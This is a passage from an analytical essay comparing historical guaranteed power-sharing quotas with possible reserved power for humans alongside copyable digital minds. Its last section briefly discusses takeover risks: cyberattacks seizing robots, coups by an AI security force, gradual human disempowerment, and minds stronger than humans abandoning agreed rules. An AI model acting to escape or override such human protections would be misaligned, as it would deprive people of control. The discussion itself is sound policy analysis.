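| Fiji, seats of 1997 | Indigenous Fijians: 23 of 46 communal seats | 51%; 57% | None | Same army | None | 12 | A government installed by the army |
| Fiji, native land | 83% of land, now about 90% | 42% in 1966; 62% | None | Same army | None | About 150 so far | In force |
| New Zealand, 1867–1993 | Māori: 4 seats, about 5% | 17%; 13% | None, except briefly in 1975–76 | The state | None | 126 | Parliament, with Māori support |
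| New Zealand since 1993 | Māori: seats set by formula, now 7 of 71 electorates | Māori electoral population now 10.4% | Recalculated after each census | The state | None | 33 so far | In force |
| Zimbabwe, 1980–87 | Whites: 20 of 100 seats | 3%; under 2% | Special protection expired after 7 years | The new government | None after independence | 7 | Parliament, with some white votes |
| Mauritius | Up to 8 of 70 seats, to balance communities | No figures since 1972 | Formula, frozen at the 1972 census | The state | None | Over 50 so far | In force |
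| South Tyrol | Public jobs in proportion to language groups | German speakers: 69.4% in 2011; 68.6% in 2024 | Recount about every 10 years | The Italian state | Austria, by diplomacy | 50 so far | In force |

Parliaments lawfully ended three of the seven guarantees that are gone: Fiji's seats of 1990, New Zealand's four seats and Zimbabwe's white seats. Force helped end the other four. In Lebanon and Cyprus, people outside the protected group fought against it. In Fiji, soldiers from the protected group brought down the constitutions of 1970 and 1997.

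### When does fighting pay?

Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would nearly always leave both better off. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) sets out reasons why states may fail to agree on one. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a side that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's terms. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war between states and also appears in models of coups and long civil wars.

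A simple version of their reasoning applies to a fixed quota. A protected group holds a share *s* of political power. If it fought the rest of the population, it would win all the power with probability *p*, and each side would suffer losses equal to a fraction *c* of that power's total value. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c* to the group and 1 − *p* − *c* to everyone else. The others have 1 − *s* without a fight, so they gain from starting one when *s* is greater than *p* + *c*. The group gains from starting one when *p* − *c* is greater than the share it expects to keep.

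Suppose *s* is 0.55, close to the Christian share of seats in Lebanon before 1989, and *c* is 0.15. If the group expects to keep its 0.55, the results are:

| Group's chance of winning (*p*) | Shares that both sides prefer to fighting | Who gains from fighting over a share of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 | The group |
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.75 | Nobody |
| 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.60 | Nobody |
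| 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.50 | The others |

The others gain from a challenge when *p* is below 0.40, and the group gains from striking when it is above 0.70. Between those points, the quota can differ widely from the balance of power without giving anyone a reason to fight. This safe range is wider the more damaging a fight would be.

Even in the last row, both sides would prefer a new share of, say, 0.40 to a fight. But the group may refuse it because the others could ask for another cut once they were stronger. Suppose the group's chance of winning is 0.55 today but will soon drop to 0.20. Fighting now is worth 0.55 − 0.15, or 0.40. After the drop, the others would never have to leave the group more than 0.20 + 0.15, or 0.35, because they would do better to fight than to give up more. If the group cares mostly about the long run, it fights now. Such a group fights whenever *p* is about to fall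 by more than 2*c*, the two sides' combined cost of fighting.

Powell's condition concerns large, rapid shifts, which are rare in populations. The indigenous share of Fiji's population rose by less than four percentage points between 1966 and 1986. When power shifts that slowly, a declining group can accept a slightly smaller share each time, because it could still fight later with almost the same chance of winning.

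A small concession can nevertheless produce a large shift if it affects future bargaining power. In Powell's example, giving up one more mile of territory matters little unless that mile contains a mountain pass. In a legislature, the equivalent might be the seat whose loss takes a group below half, or the vote it needs to block an amendment. The separate majorities that Makarios wanted to abolish in Cyprus mattered in the same way.

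The advantage of striking first can also make a settlement impossible. Suppose the side that strikes first raises its chance of winning by *f*, and the side that waits loses the same amount. In this simplified version, no division is safe from both sides once *f* is greater than *c*, because each can do better by striking first. Coups, such as Fiji's in 1987, give a large advantage to whoever strikes first.

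Powell also argues that a prize does not cause war merely because it cannot be divided. Two sides could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as in a war and none of the destruction. The difficulty is getting the loser to abide by the draw. A rotating presidency, as proposed for Cyprus, raises the same difficulty, because the community that goes first has to give up the office on time.

### Which cases fit

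A group's chance of winning depends on arms, allies and money as well as numbers, so it can change quickly. In Lebanon in early 1976, Jumblatt refused equal halves. With *c* at 0.15, the model predicts that refusal if he put the Christian parties' chance of winning below 0.35. Within months the Syrian army had rescued those parties, although the size of every community had barely changed. The war fits the first inequality, in which outsiders challenge a share that is too large, but Palestinian arms and Syrian troops changed *p* far more than births did.

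Cyprus fits the same inequality only if Greek Cypriot leaders expected Turkey to stay out. Greek Cypriots outnumbered Turkish Cypriots by about four to one, so the Turkish Cypriots' 30 percent of the seats and strong vetoes were more than they could have won by force without outside help. Turkey's army reversed the balance of force in 1974. Greek Cypriot leaders may have misjudged Turkey in 1963, or they may have hoped to change the constitution without a war, and neither possibility is a pure commitment problem.

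In Zimbabwe, whites had 20 percent of the seats, but their real share of power was far below that because those seats could not block an ordinary law. The inequality appears to hold by a wide margin if power is measured by seats, since whites had very little chance of winning a contest by 1987.

Fiji in 1987 is the clearest example of the second inequality, in which the protected group uses force. If an almost entirely indigenous army gave the movement against the new government a 0.9 chance of success, a coup was worth 0.75 to the movement, even after subtracting 0.15 for its losses. That was also true in earlier years, but no coup occurred then because an indigenous-led party was governing, which was worth much more than 42 percent of the seats. So *s* has to include control of the government, which an election can change in a day. The crisis of 2000 also followed a change of government,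 but it fits less well because most soldiers did not join the gunmen.

The model treats each community as a single actor, which is doubtful in Fiji. Powell describes a faction that takes its own side into a fight because victory improves the faction's chance of staying in power, even though the side as a whole would be better off not fighting. Politicians who had just lost office in 1987 likewise had more to gain from a coup than most indigenous voters did. The model's two players do not fit the 2006 coup, in which an indigenous commander overthrew an indigenous prime minister.

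New Zealand's four seats satisfy neither inequality. With 5 percent of the seats and a *c* of 0.15, Māori would have gained from fighting only if their chance of winning had been above 20 percent. The majority would not have gained from fighting over such a small share even if it had been certain to win. South Tyrol, Mauritius, Fiji's land guarantee and New Zealand's present formula also satisfy neither inequality.

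Present-day Lebanon is harder to explain. Christians hold half the seats, make up about a third of citizens and have had no militia comparable to Hezbollah's. If their chance of winning were 0.30, others would gain from a challenge unless *c* was at least 0.20. Memories of a fifteen-year war could easily make *c* that high, and Shia leaders had other sources of power. But this explanation relies on a value of *c* chosen after the result was known. Nobody measured *p* or *c* in any of these countries, so the model is more useful for working out what would have to be true than for proving why a guarantee failed.

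### What larger samples show

In *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, Ogliari, Morelli and Hong (2023) used machine learning to estimate the military strength of ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East from 1992 to 2012, based on the groups' characteristics and the outcomes of civil conflicts. They then compared each group's strength with its political power. Groups with a large gap between the two were about 30 percent more likely to fight the government than other groups in the same country and year. Small gaps made no difference, as one would expect if fighting is destructive. Large gaps were also associated with bigger conflicts, and with conflicts over central power rather than autonomy.

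This supports the basic idea, but mainly for groups whose military strength exceeds their share of political power. Ogliari and colleagues call the opposite case, a group with political power but little military strength, rare. Zimbabwe's whites were in that position in 1987, as were Turkish Cypriots if Turkey stayed out. The study therefore provides little evidence about over-represented minorities. It also implies that proportional representation is not a sure remedy, since a group with 30 percent of the votes may have a much higher or lower chance of winning a war.

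Population change predicts civil war less well than accounts of Lebanon often assume. Toft's *Ethnic Demographic Transitions and Civil War* (2007) sorted 588 cases from 1945 to 1994 by whether the majority and the minority were growing, shrinking or stable. Both were stable in 80 percent of cases. Toft counted only wars over who would govern, with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. In the 29 cases where the majority shrank and the minority was stable, the odds of war were roughly five to seven times as high as in the comparison cases. But in the 40 cases where the majority shrank and the minority grew, as Lebanon is usually described, Toft found no significant effect on the odds of war.

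It is hard to see why a growing rival should be less dangerous than a stable one, and with so few cases the contrast may be partly chance. In the same analysis, war was more likely when the two groups were close in size and, in most versions, when their sizes were changing quickly. These results are easier to interpret. They fit Powell's emphasis on rapid shifts and the difference between Lebanon, where the two religions were nearly equal, and New Zealand, where one group was much larger.

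Rules that guarantee a place in power seem to reduce one kind of conflict and increase another. In *Power-sharing: Institutions, Behavior, and Peace* (2019), Bormann, Cederman and colleagues combined data on formal rules from 1975 to 2010 with data on which ethnic groups took part in government. Their index of inclusive rules covers reserved seats, reserved executive posts, mandatory coalitions, mutual vetoes and quotas in the army. They counted a conflict once it caused 25 battle deaths in a year. Countries with more inclusive rules had more groups in government, but their overall risk of ethnic conflict was not clearly different.

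That result combined two opposite effects. Including more groups made rebellion by excluded groups less likely and fighting between partners in government more likely. Going from no inclusive rules to all of them raised the yearly probability of infighting by 0.023 percentage points and lowered that of rebellion by 0.017 percentage points. Both changes are small, but both kinds of conflict are rare. The higher risk of infighting fits Lebanon and Cyprus, where the communities that went to war were the ones named in the settlement.

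Bormann and colleagues found little sign that formal rules affected conflict except by changing who actually governed. That would help explain why the Cypriot articles stopped protecting anyone after 1963, although nobody repealed them. The researchers also tested the reverse, treating practice as the cause and rules as the result, and found that nearly all of practice's effect on conflict was independent of the rules.

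Juon (2020), in *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity*, compared corporate and liberal power-sharing using a dataset of 180 countries since the Second World War. Corporate rules reduced grievances and the risk of conflict among the groups they named, but provoked a backlash from other groups. Liberal rules had only weak effects. Juon had expected corporate systems to become more dangerous over time as they hardened ethnic divisions, but found only limited support for this. That finding counts against the view that a fixed quota must eventually break down, as does the long survival of several guarantees in the table.

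The case for liberal systems looks stronger when the outcome measured is democracy rather than peace. Juon and Bochsler, in *The two faces of power-sharing* (2022), studied 138 multi-ethnic countries from 1945 to 2016. Liberal rules were associated with markedly more democracy, while corporate rules had mixed or negative effects. Lebanon was their example of a corporate system with long periods of stability but serious democratic failings. A government choosing between the two may therefore have to weigh greater reassurance for particular groups against freer political competition for everyone.

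Recent work questions whether that is the right choice to study. *The False Promise of Liberal Consociations* (2026) argues that the liberal type is not very liberal, and prefers Lijphart's older terms, self-determination and pre-determination. Raffoul (2026), in *Why Some Power-Sharing Governments Sustain Peace*, looks at political parties instead. Coalitions were associated with longer peace where most parties were multi-ethnic than where each community had its own parties. The least stable coalitions were those that moderates formed before an election to keep extremists out, which is the kind Horowitz recommends. Hardliners left outside could threaten a coup or a return to violence.

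Raffoul uses Mauritius to study the main risk of multi-ethnic parties, which is that minority members hold seats but have little influence. The Mauritian record also suggests that a reserved seat may cause less trouble when it is a small correction to a system in which parties already seek votes from several communities.

Courts and civil liberties may matter more than guaranteed places in government. Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016), in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, found that only rules limiting what governments can do to people, such as civil liberties protected by independent judges, reduced civil war. *Engineering Democracy?* (2026) studied 155 countries from 1975 to 2015 and found that such rules also had the most consistent effect on the quality of democracy. They protect people whether or not their community has a quota, and they don't need updating when populations change.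 But they depend on the government obeying its judges, which Fiji's government did not do in 2009.

### What the samples leave out

None of these studies tests whether a quota becomes more dangerous as it diverges from the groups' actual shares of the population. Toft measured changes in population but not the shares of power that groups had been promised. Bormann and colleagues measured those promises without tracking how far they had diverged from the population. Their index also combines reserved seats with vetoes and army quotas, so the effect of the seats alone cannot be isolated, and their analysis of infighting is based on only 15 conflicts.

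A simple comparison of countries would also make quotas look more harmful than they are. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, found that inclusive rules are common in countries that have recently had a civil war. Such countries are more likely to fight again whatever their constitutions contain. Gates and colleagues may also have overstated the benefit of strong courts, because these are rarer in countries that have recently been at war.

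Researchers have tried to correct for this. Bormann and colleagues control for colonial history, income, population and earlier wars, and Juon uses colonial history to isolate differences in institutions that did not arise from recent tension. Juon's method works only if colonial rule affected later conflict through those institutions alone. Fiji casts doubt on this because colonial rule shaped its communal seats, its land law and the ethnic make-up of its army.

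### Five explanations against the table

The size of the gap between a group's share of seats and its share of the population predicts very little about whether a fixed share will break down. Similar ratios of seats to population had opposite results in Cyprus and present-day Lebanon. Zimbabwe's whites had by far the highest ratio of any group, yet they lost their seats peacefully. Fiji's soldiers staged a coup on behalf of a group that was slightly under-represented.

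This explanation is more promising if it is limited to groups that held a majority of seats without being a majority of the people, as Lebanon's Christians did before the war and indigenous Fijians did under the 1990 constitution. Lebanon's arrangement ended after the war, while Fiji's ended by a unanimous vote after seven years. Indigenous Fijians were becoming a majority when they gave up their extra seats, so they had less to lose from the change each year. Lebanon's Christians would have been giving up protection just as they came to need it. With only two cases, this is no more than a reasonable guess.

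A rule for updating quotas seems to help, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. New Zealand's present formula and South Tyrol's recount have both worked without violence, but neither has had to handle a large transfer of power between rivals of similar strength. Quotas have also lasted without updates, as New Zealand's earlier one did for 126 years, and Mauritius has used the same census for half a century. Countries where communities trust each other enough to accept a count may also be the least likely to fight over a quota.

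Whether a quota can be changed lawfully also affects whether it breaks down. Zimbabwe's expiry date gave the majority a reason to wait, while the Cypriot ban on amendment left reformers no lawful route. A lawful route is not always enough, however. Lebanon's politicians had one, but fear kept them from using it.

Vetoes explain deadlock better than they explain collapse. Of the cases in the table, Cyprus had the strongest vetoes and the shortest-lived quotas, but Lebanon has had both cabinet vetoes and an equal split of seats between Christians and Muslims for decades. The difference may be that Cypriots also disagreed about whether their state should exist.

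Control of force is the best guide to who can break a guarantee. It explains the outcome of every Fijian coup and the Greek Cypriots' ability to run the state alone after 1963. Where the state held nearly all the force and no community had its own army, as in New Zealand, Mauritius and South Tyrol, disputes over shares stayed in parliaments and courts. Those places differ from Fiji and Lebanon in many other ways, including wealth and the size of the groups, so control of force may not fully explain the difference.

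Control of force is much less useful for predicting when a fixed share will break down. Fiji's army was almost entirely indigenous for seventeen years before its first coup, and Mugabe's government could have removed the white seats by force well before 1987. Both waited until their prospects in peaceful politics changed, through a lost election in Fiji and a date set in the constitution in Zimbabwe.

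Outside guarantors have the most uneven record. Three states guaranteed the constitution of Cyprus, and two of them supported communities with opposite aims. Austria has supported South Tyrol's autonomy through diplomacy. It has no troops there, and no rival guarantor supports the Italian side.

Bahout (2016), in *The Unraveling of Lebanon's Taif Agreement*, credits Syria with much of the Lebanese system's stability and blames much of the later disorder on Syria's absence. He also writes that Syria aggravated the divisions between Sunnis and Shia while managing them. But the quota has outlasted Syrian control, and Fiji's land guarantee and New Zealand's Māori seats have lasted far longer with no foreign guarantor.

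## Reserving political power for biological humans

In the countries compared so far, a community's share of the population changed by less than one percentage point a year, because people take decades to grow up and have children. Computers can copy software in minutes, so if some computer systems were minds with interests of their own and had the vote, humans could become a minority of voters within a few elections. One possible response is to guarantee biological humans a share of power, much as Lebanon guaranteed one to Christians.

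A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and could have interests of its own. It might be an advanced AI or an emulated brain, which is a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain. Experts disagree about whether any digital minds exist yet.

### Copying and one person, one vote

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman set out the problem in two papers written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from the fact that software can be copied quickly and exactly. Companies can keep building computers as long as the copies earn enough to pay for them, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within part of one lifetime. If digital minds became an enormous majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, "including control over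 transfer payments and the system of property rights".

Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income. If the state pays everyone the same amount, the payment falls as digital minds multiply, until it is enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a human. Dividing the money by how much good it does would not help humans either, because the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. They conclude that avoiding this outcome would take some mixture of favouring humans over minds with equal moral status and restricting how fast digital minds reproduce.

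In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of ideas they call tentative, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that someone could choose the new voters' opinions. They write that once minds that will support any cause can be mass-produced, society must "either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". Otherwise, a party that needed ten million more votes could pay to create ten million loyal supporters.

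### How quickly could humans become a minority?

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how long digital minds would take to match various numbers of humans in collective "welfare capacity", or total capacity to be benefited or harmed. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were one year to match 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion.

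These answers do not measure the number of voters, because one mind with an enormous capacity for happiness could count as much as thousands of people. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. A few respondents expected far slower growth, and the mean time to match a billion humans was 89 years even without those who answered "never".

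A fixed share of seats would come under great strain even if the number of digital minds grew more slowly than the median answers imply. Suppose 8 billion humans hold half the seats in a world parliament, and the number of digital minds starts at 8 million and doubles every year.

| Year | Digital minds | Human share of population | Human representation ratio | Weight of one human relative to one digital mind |
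|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 million | 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 256 million | 96.9% | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 8.2 billion | 49.4% | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 33 billion | 19.6% | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 14 | 131 billion | 5.8% | 8.7 | 16 |
| 20 | 8.4 trillion | 0.1% | 525 | 1,049 |

The two populations are equal after about ten years. Four years later, humans are about 6 percent of the population but have half the seats, so their representation ratio is close to 9, between the ratios of Zimbabwe's whites in 1980 and 1987. That share of seats would let humans block any ordinary law, which Zimbabwe's whites could not do.

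Reserving a fixed half of the seats for humans would badly under-represent them in the early years. The 8 million digital minds would hold the other half, so each would have as much representation as 1,000 humans. A guarantee for humans would therefore have to be a minimum share, with seats otherwise allocated by population. The Annan Plan would have given Turkish Cypriots such a minimum.

The next table compares the speed of the change with the historical cases.

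| Group | Period | Change in share of population | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| German speakers, South Tyrol | 2011–2024 | 69.4% to 68.6% | 0.1 |
| Indigenous Fijians | 1966–1986 | 42.4% to 46.0% | 0.2 |
| Christians on Lebanon's citizens' register | 1932–2006 | about 59% to 35% | 0.3 |
| Māori | 1867–1886 | 17% to 7% | 0.5 |
| Indigenous Fijians | 1996–2007 | 50.8% to 56.8% | 0.5 |
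| Humans in the example | Years 9–11 | 66% to 33% | 17 |

Around the time the two populations are equal, the human share would fall about thirty times as fast as any group's share changed in these cases. Recounts would not keep up, because the digital population would grow 32-fold between New Zealand's five-yearly censuses and about 1,000-fold between South Tyrol's ten-yearly counts. If power shifted with population, the change would also be large and rapid enough to meet Powell's condition for war.

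Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects slower growth. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. Most would probably be companions, assistants and game characters for consumers, and the number of humans limits demand for those. Growth from, say, 300 million in 2032 to 3 billion in 2050 would mean doubling about every five and a half years. At that pace, the human share would still fall by about three percentage points a year around the time the two populations were equal, roughly six times as fast as in the fastest historical case. Shiller counts systems that have traits such as stable goals and a personality, whether or not they are conscious, so many of them might have no claim to a vote.

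### No vote for digital minds

The simplest way to protect human control of elections is to give digital minds no vote. It requires no census or quota, and since humans hold all the votes today, an ordinary law is enough. Humans could change the law later if they learned more about which systems are conscious.

Several US states have gone further and denied AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee became the fourth on 28 April 2026, after its House voted 93 to 2, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. In *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Tennessee House Republicans cited attempts to run AI systems for public office in Wyoming and abroad.

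Lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills of this type since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but in September AI Frontiers did not list Oklahoma among the states with such a law. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems "nonsentient". Later in September, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

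These laws have little immediate effect because AI systems already had no legal rights. They mainly stop judges from recognising such rights. Protecting elections was only one motive. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of the bills, lists religious belief, child safety and the fear that companies will blame their software for harms as other motives. The earliest bills were largely a reaction to campaigns for legal rights for rivers and other natural objects.

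A ban only on AI voting would do more to address the problem of copying while ruling out less, as AI Frontiers suggests. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate. A corporation can own property and be sued but cannot vote, and an AI system could have a similar status. Some governments are considering steps in that direction. Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run alone, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, according to *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026).

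If digital minds have interests, excluding them gives them a representation ratio of zero, like Bosnia's "Others". Delaying their admission would also make it more abrupt. In the example, first granting them votes in year 14 would cut the human share of the electorate from 100 percent to 6 percent in a day. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected something like this delay. Their median forecast was that ten years after the first digital mind, only 30 percent of citizens would favour giving digital minds civil rights such as self-ownership. By then, on the median forecast for growth, digital minds would have the welfare capacity of a trillion humans.

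### A human share, a human chamber or a veto

Guaranteeing biological humans at least half the seats would let digital minds into politics without letting them govern alone. The rule would also be easy to understand and check. But neither side could pass a law without the other, and the growing digital majority would have more reason every year to resent this.

Reserving half the seats for humans would not stop people from copying digital minds to win the other half. Suppose one company's copies made up 90 percent of digital voters and all voted as the company wished. Under proportional representation, they would win 45 percent of all seats, and the company could then pass any law with the support of just over a tenth of the human members. Everyone who could afford to make digital minds would still compete to manufacture votes.

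Another option is a separate human chamber that would have to consent to laws on a short list of subjects, such as human property and physical safety. Its power would not shrink as humans became a smaller share of the population. Digital minds could then govern their own affairs by majority. Fiji's chiefs once held a veto like this over changes to land law. The tax deadlocks in Cyprus suggest that a longer list would be risky.

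A human veto would also be slow. Shulman and Bostrom consider it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times as fast as humans. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a month's wait for a human committee would feel like 83 years. Even digital minds that accepted human vetoes in principle would have a strong reason to bypass them on urgent matters.

The two papers by Bostrom and Shulman make suggestions about who may create new minds, how copies vote and what motives the new minds have, but neither paper proposes reserved seats or a human chamber.

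### Sharing votes among copies

Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change to stop the richest faction from winning elections with "voting-clones". One rule they suggest would require people who duplicate themselves to share their voting power with the copies. If a mind with one vote made 999 copies, each of the 1,000 minds would have a thousandth of a vote. Copying would therefore not increase total voting power, and the rule would apply equally to humans and digital minds.

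Deciding what counts as a copy is difficult. A company could train a million slightly different minds, all loyal to it, and claim a full vote for each. The law could respond by giving all minds from the same developer a single shared vote, but that would come close to giving digital minds no vote at all. After fifty years of separate lives, two copies might also be no more alike than human twins, who each have a full vote.

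Even counting individual AIs is hard. Shiller notes that a single model on one cluster of computers might act as a virtual friend to each of a hundred people. Those friends could count as a hundred voters or one. The choice would matter far more than whether to count emigrants in Lebanon's 1932 census, because counting each friend separately would let the owner of the computers multiply the population by any number.

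Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) describes a paper by Claudio Zucca on AI systems that are legal persons with limited liability. If such entities cost almost nothing to create, owners can split their business among many of them, each with very little capital to pay for harm. Requirements that apply to each entity then become ineffective, and a rule of one vote per entity would fail for the same reason.

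### Limiting how many minds anyone can make

Governments could instead limit the copying of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that lets people turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They think societies would restrict its use, because the children would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Would-be parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child, or obtain one of a fixed number of permits. Similar rules could apply to copying digital minds.

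Even a loose limit on growth would delay equality by decades. In the example, growth of 10 percent a year instead of 100 percent would move it from year 10 to about year 72. With growth of 1 percent a year, it would take almost 700 years. The population would then change slowly enough for the two sides to adjust their shares along the way, as South Tyrol does.

Enforcing a limit on copying would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor privately owned computers capable of running digital minds, partly to prevent secret abuse of those minds. A limit in one country would also give an advantage to countries that allowed more copying, since more digital minds could mean more output and perhaps more military strength. If someone made a million illegal copies, those copies might still have moral claims. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might give such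 copies less political power than similar minds, to remove the incentive to create them.

Caviola and Saad asked about a complete moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. Only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it would be bad. Those who favoured a pause wanted time to prepare institutions. Critics worried that computing power would build up during the pause, so digital minds would appear all at once when it ended.

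### Guaranteeing property instead of votes

Humans might care less about outvoting digital minds than about keeping a good life. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99 percent to digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. The third is almost ideal for anyone who wants the greatest total welfare, and humans could also do very well under it. If digital minds made total wealth 10,000 times as large, 0.01 percent of it would equal everything humans have today.

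In the later paper, Bostrom and Shulman consider larger minimums. The most ambitious would give existing humanity control of a share such as 10 percent of all accessible resources and wealth. They see a plausible but weaker case for this one.

Property has an advantage over reserved seats because one group can own it without governing the other, as Fiji's ban on selling native land shows. But the owners of that land also vote and supply most of Fiji's soldiers. A small human minority without votes would depend on laws that others could rewrite. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that current property arrangements offer a stable framework, because most future resources lie in outer space. A society that reached those resources first could grow until everyone else was powerless against it.

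A small human share might be safe because taking it would require more resources than it was worth. That protection weakens if taking it becomes easy. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a cyberattack could transfer robots and computers to the attacker instead of destroying them. They want any AI security force to answer to several groups in society at once, with safeguards against a coup, and Fiji's coups support that advice.

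According to AI Frontiers, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems might need to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. If a system broke the law, a court could take away its money and computing power. This might make humans safer without giving AI the vote. Hoel and Aguirre disagree, arguing that granting AI almost any right, including the right to run a company, starts a slide towards humans losing power.

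### Making minds that support the guarantee

To protect humans over the long term, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that have good lives and want to uphold the rules protecting humans. These minds would also design their successors to want the same. In the later paper, they describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to permanently enforce an agreement, which could be one on minority rights. Two parties that distrust each other could build such a system together so that both understand how it works.

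No constitution discussed so far could make the majority obey it, as Turkish Cypriots found. A majority of such minds would sincerely want to keep the promise, which would protect biological humans much better.

The plan depends on being able to choose a mind's motives reliably and check them afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the less skilled party might miss a flaw the other had hidden in a treaty bot. The same technique could enforce tyranny just as permanently. A mistake in the original agreement would also be very hard to correct, as it was in Cyprus.

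### Would a permanent reserve be unjust?

Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. If a retired teacher had an emulation that thought and felt exactly as she does, her vote in year 14 of the example would weigh 16 times as much as the emulation's, solely because she has a biological brain. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such a rule would be "akin to espousing some doctrine of racial supremacy". In the later paper, they say that principles against discrimination matter most for keeping digital minds from becoming an "abused subordinate caste".

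One reply is that equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. People may do more for their own children than for strangers, and states do more for their citizens than for foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom argue that social ties would not justify favouring all humans over all digital minds, because a person might be closer to an AI colleague or assistant than to a human on the other side of the world.

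Their better reply is to ask whether the same rule would be acceptable for humans with the same abilities. Limiting rapid copying passes this test, as does making clones share a vote. A reserve for biological humans passes less easily, because it would favour a human over a digital mind that had never copied itself. The objection is therefore much stronger against reserved seats than against rules about copying.

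Humans could also defend a reserve as protection for a vulnerable minority. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to the support societies give to the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family. This is a good argument for guaranteeing humans safety, property and a voice, but a weaker one for giving them half the seats, since few people think a minority of 6 percent needs the power to block every law to be safe.

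Digital minds might agree to the arrangement, but their makers could have designed them to agree. Most people would object to parents who engineered a child to accept a lower rank. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some set of preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good results. They also think a mild preference for respecting humans might cause a digital mind no inner conflict. But in the later paper they write that engineered consent does not reliably protect AI systems. Their agreement would make a reserve more stable, but it would not settle whether the reserve was fair.

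The objection does not apply if digital minds have no such claims. Hoel and Aguirre argue that today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and that, even if they were, their swarm-like nature means they would lack the lasting, unified experience that personhood requires. But Hoel and Aguirre do not rule out artificial consciousness altogether, so their argument supports withholding votes from present systems more than it supports permanently excluding all future ones.

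Recognising equal claims need not leave humans defenceless. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that US law could treat some AI systems as persons and still require a switch that suspends dangerous ones. Their proposal preserves a suspended system's state so that it can resume later, and it requires regular safety reviews. If such systems could vote, the reviewers would have to be independent of anyone who would gain from suspending opposing voters.

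### Votes without economic weight

All these options assume that a vote gives its holder some power. Governments also have reason to listen to their people because they pay taxes, do the work and serve in the army. If AI systems took over most of those roles, a government could ignore its human citizens much more easily. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes humans losing influence step by step as institutions stop needing them.

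On this view, guaranteeing humans half of the seats might do little to protect them. The human members would still depend on AI systems to draft bills, carry them out and tell voters what was happening. Shulman and Bostrom also expect competition from digital minds to push wages down, possibly below what a human needs to live on. Many human voters would then depend on payments from a state that no longer needed them. Denying AI votes or personhood would not prevent this, because companies could still replace workers with AI that had no rights.

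Votes are still useful under this argument, because humans also have economic influence today and could use both to secure ownership of the companies and computers that would produce most future wealth. But a guarantee of seats would probably fail if humans lost all their other sources of influence.

### Where the comparison with communities fails

Companies and governments could choose how fast digital minds multiply and how they vote, whereas nobody chose how fast Lebanon's Shia or Fiji's Indians would multiply or how their children would vote. A sudden rise in the digital population would therefore be someone's decision, which a law might have prevented. One group of humans could also use digital minds to gain power over another. AI Frontiers warns that one company could concentrate power in itself by creating huge numbers of "persons" with votes. A quota between humans and digital minds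 would not address that danger, because the company's owners would be human.

Digital minds may not form a community. Shulman and Bostrom write that some could differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Putting all of them on one communal roll would make even less sense than placing Armenians and Maronites in the Greek community of Cyprus.

In the historical cases, both communities already existed when their leaders made the bargain, whereas most digital minds do not exist yet and so cannot negotiate. Humans can therefore write whatever rules they like, and for a while they will have the force to uphold them. But minds that had no part in making the rules might feel little obligation to keep them once they were stronger than humans, unless their makers had given them a reason to.

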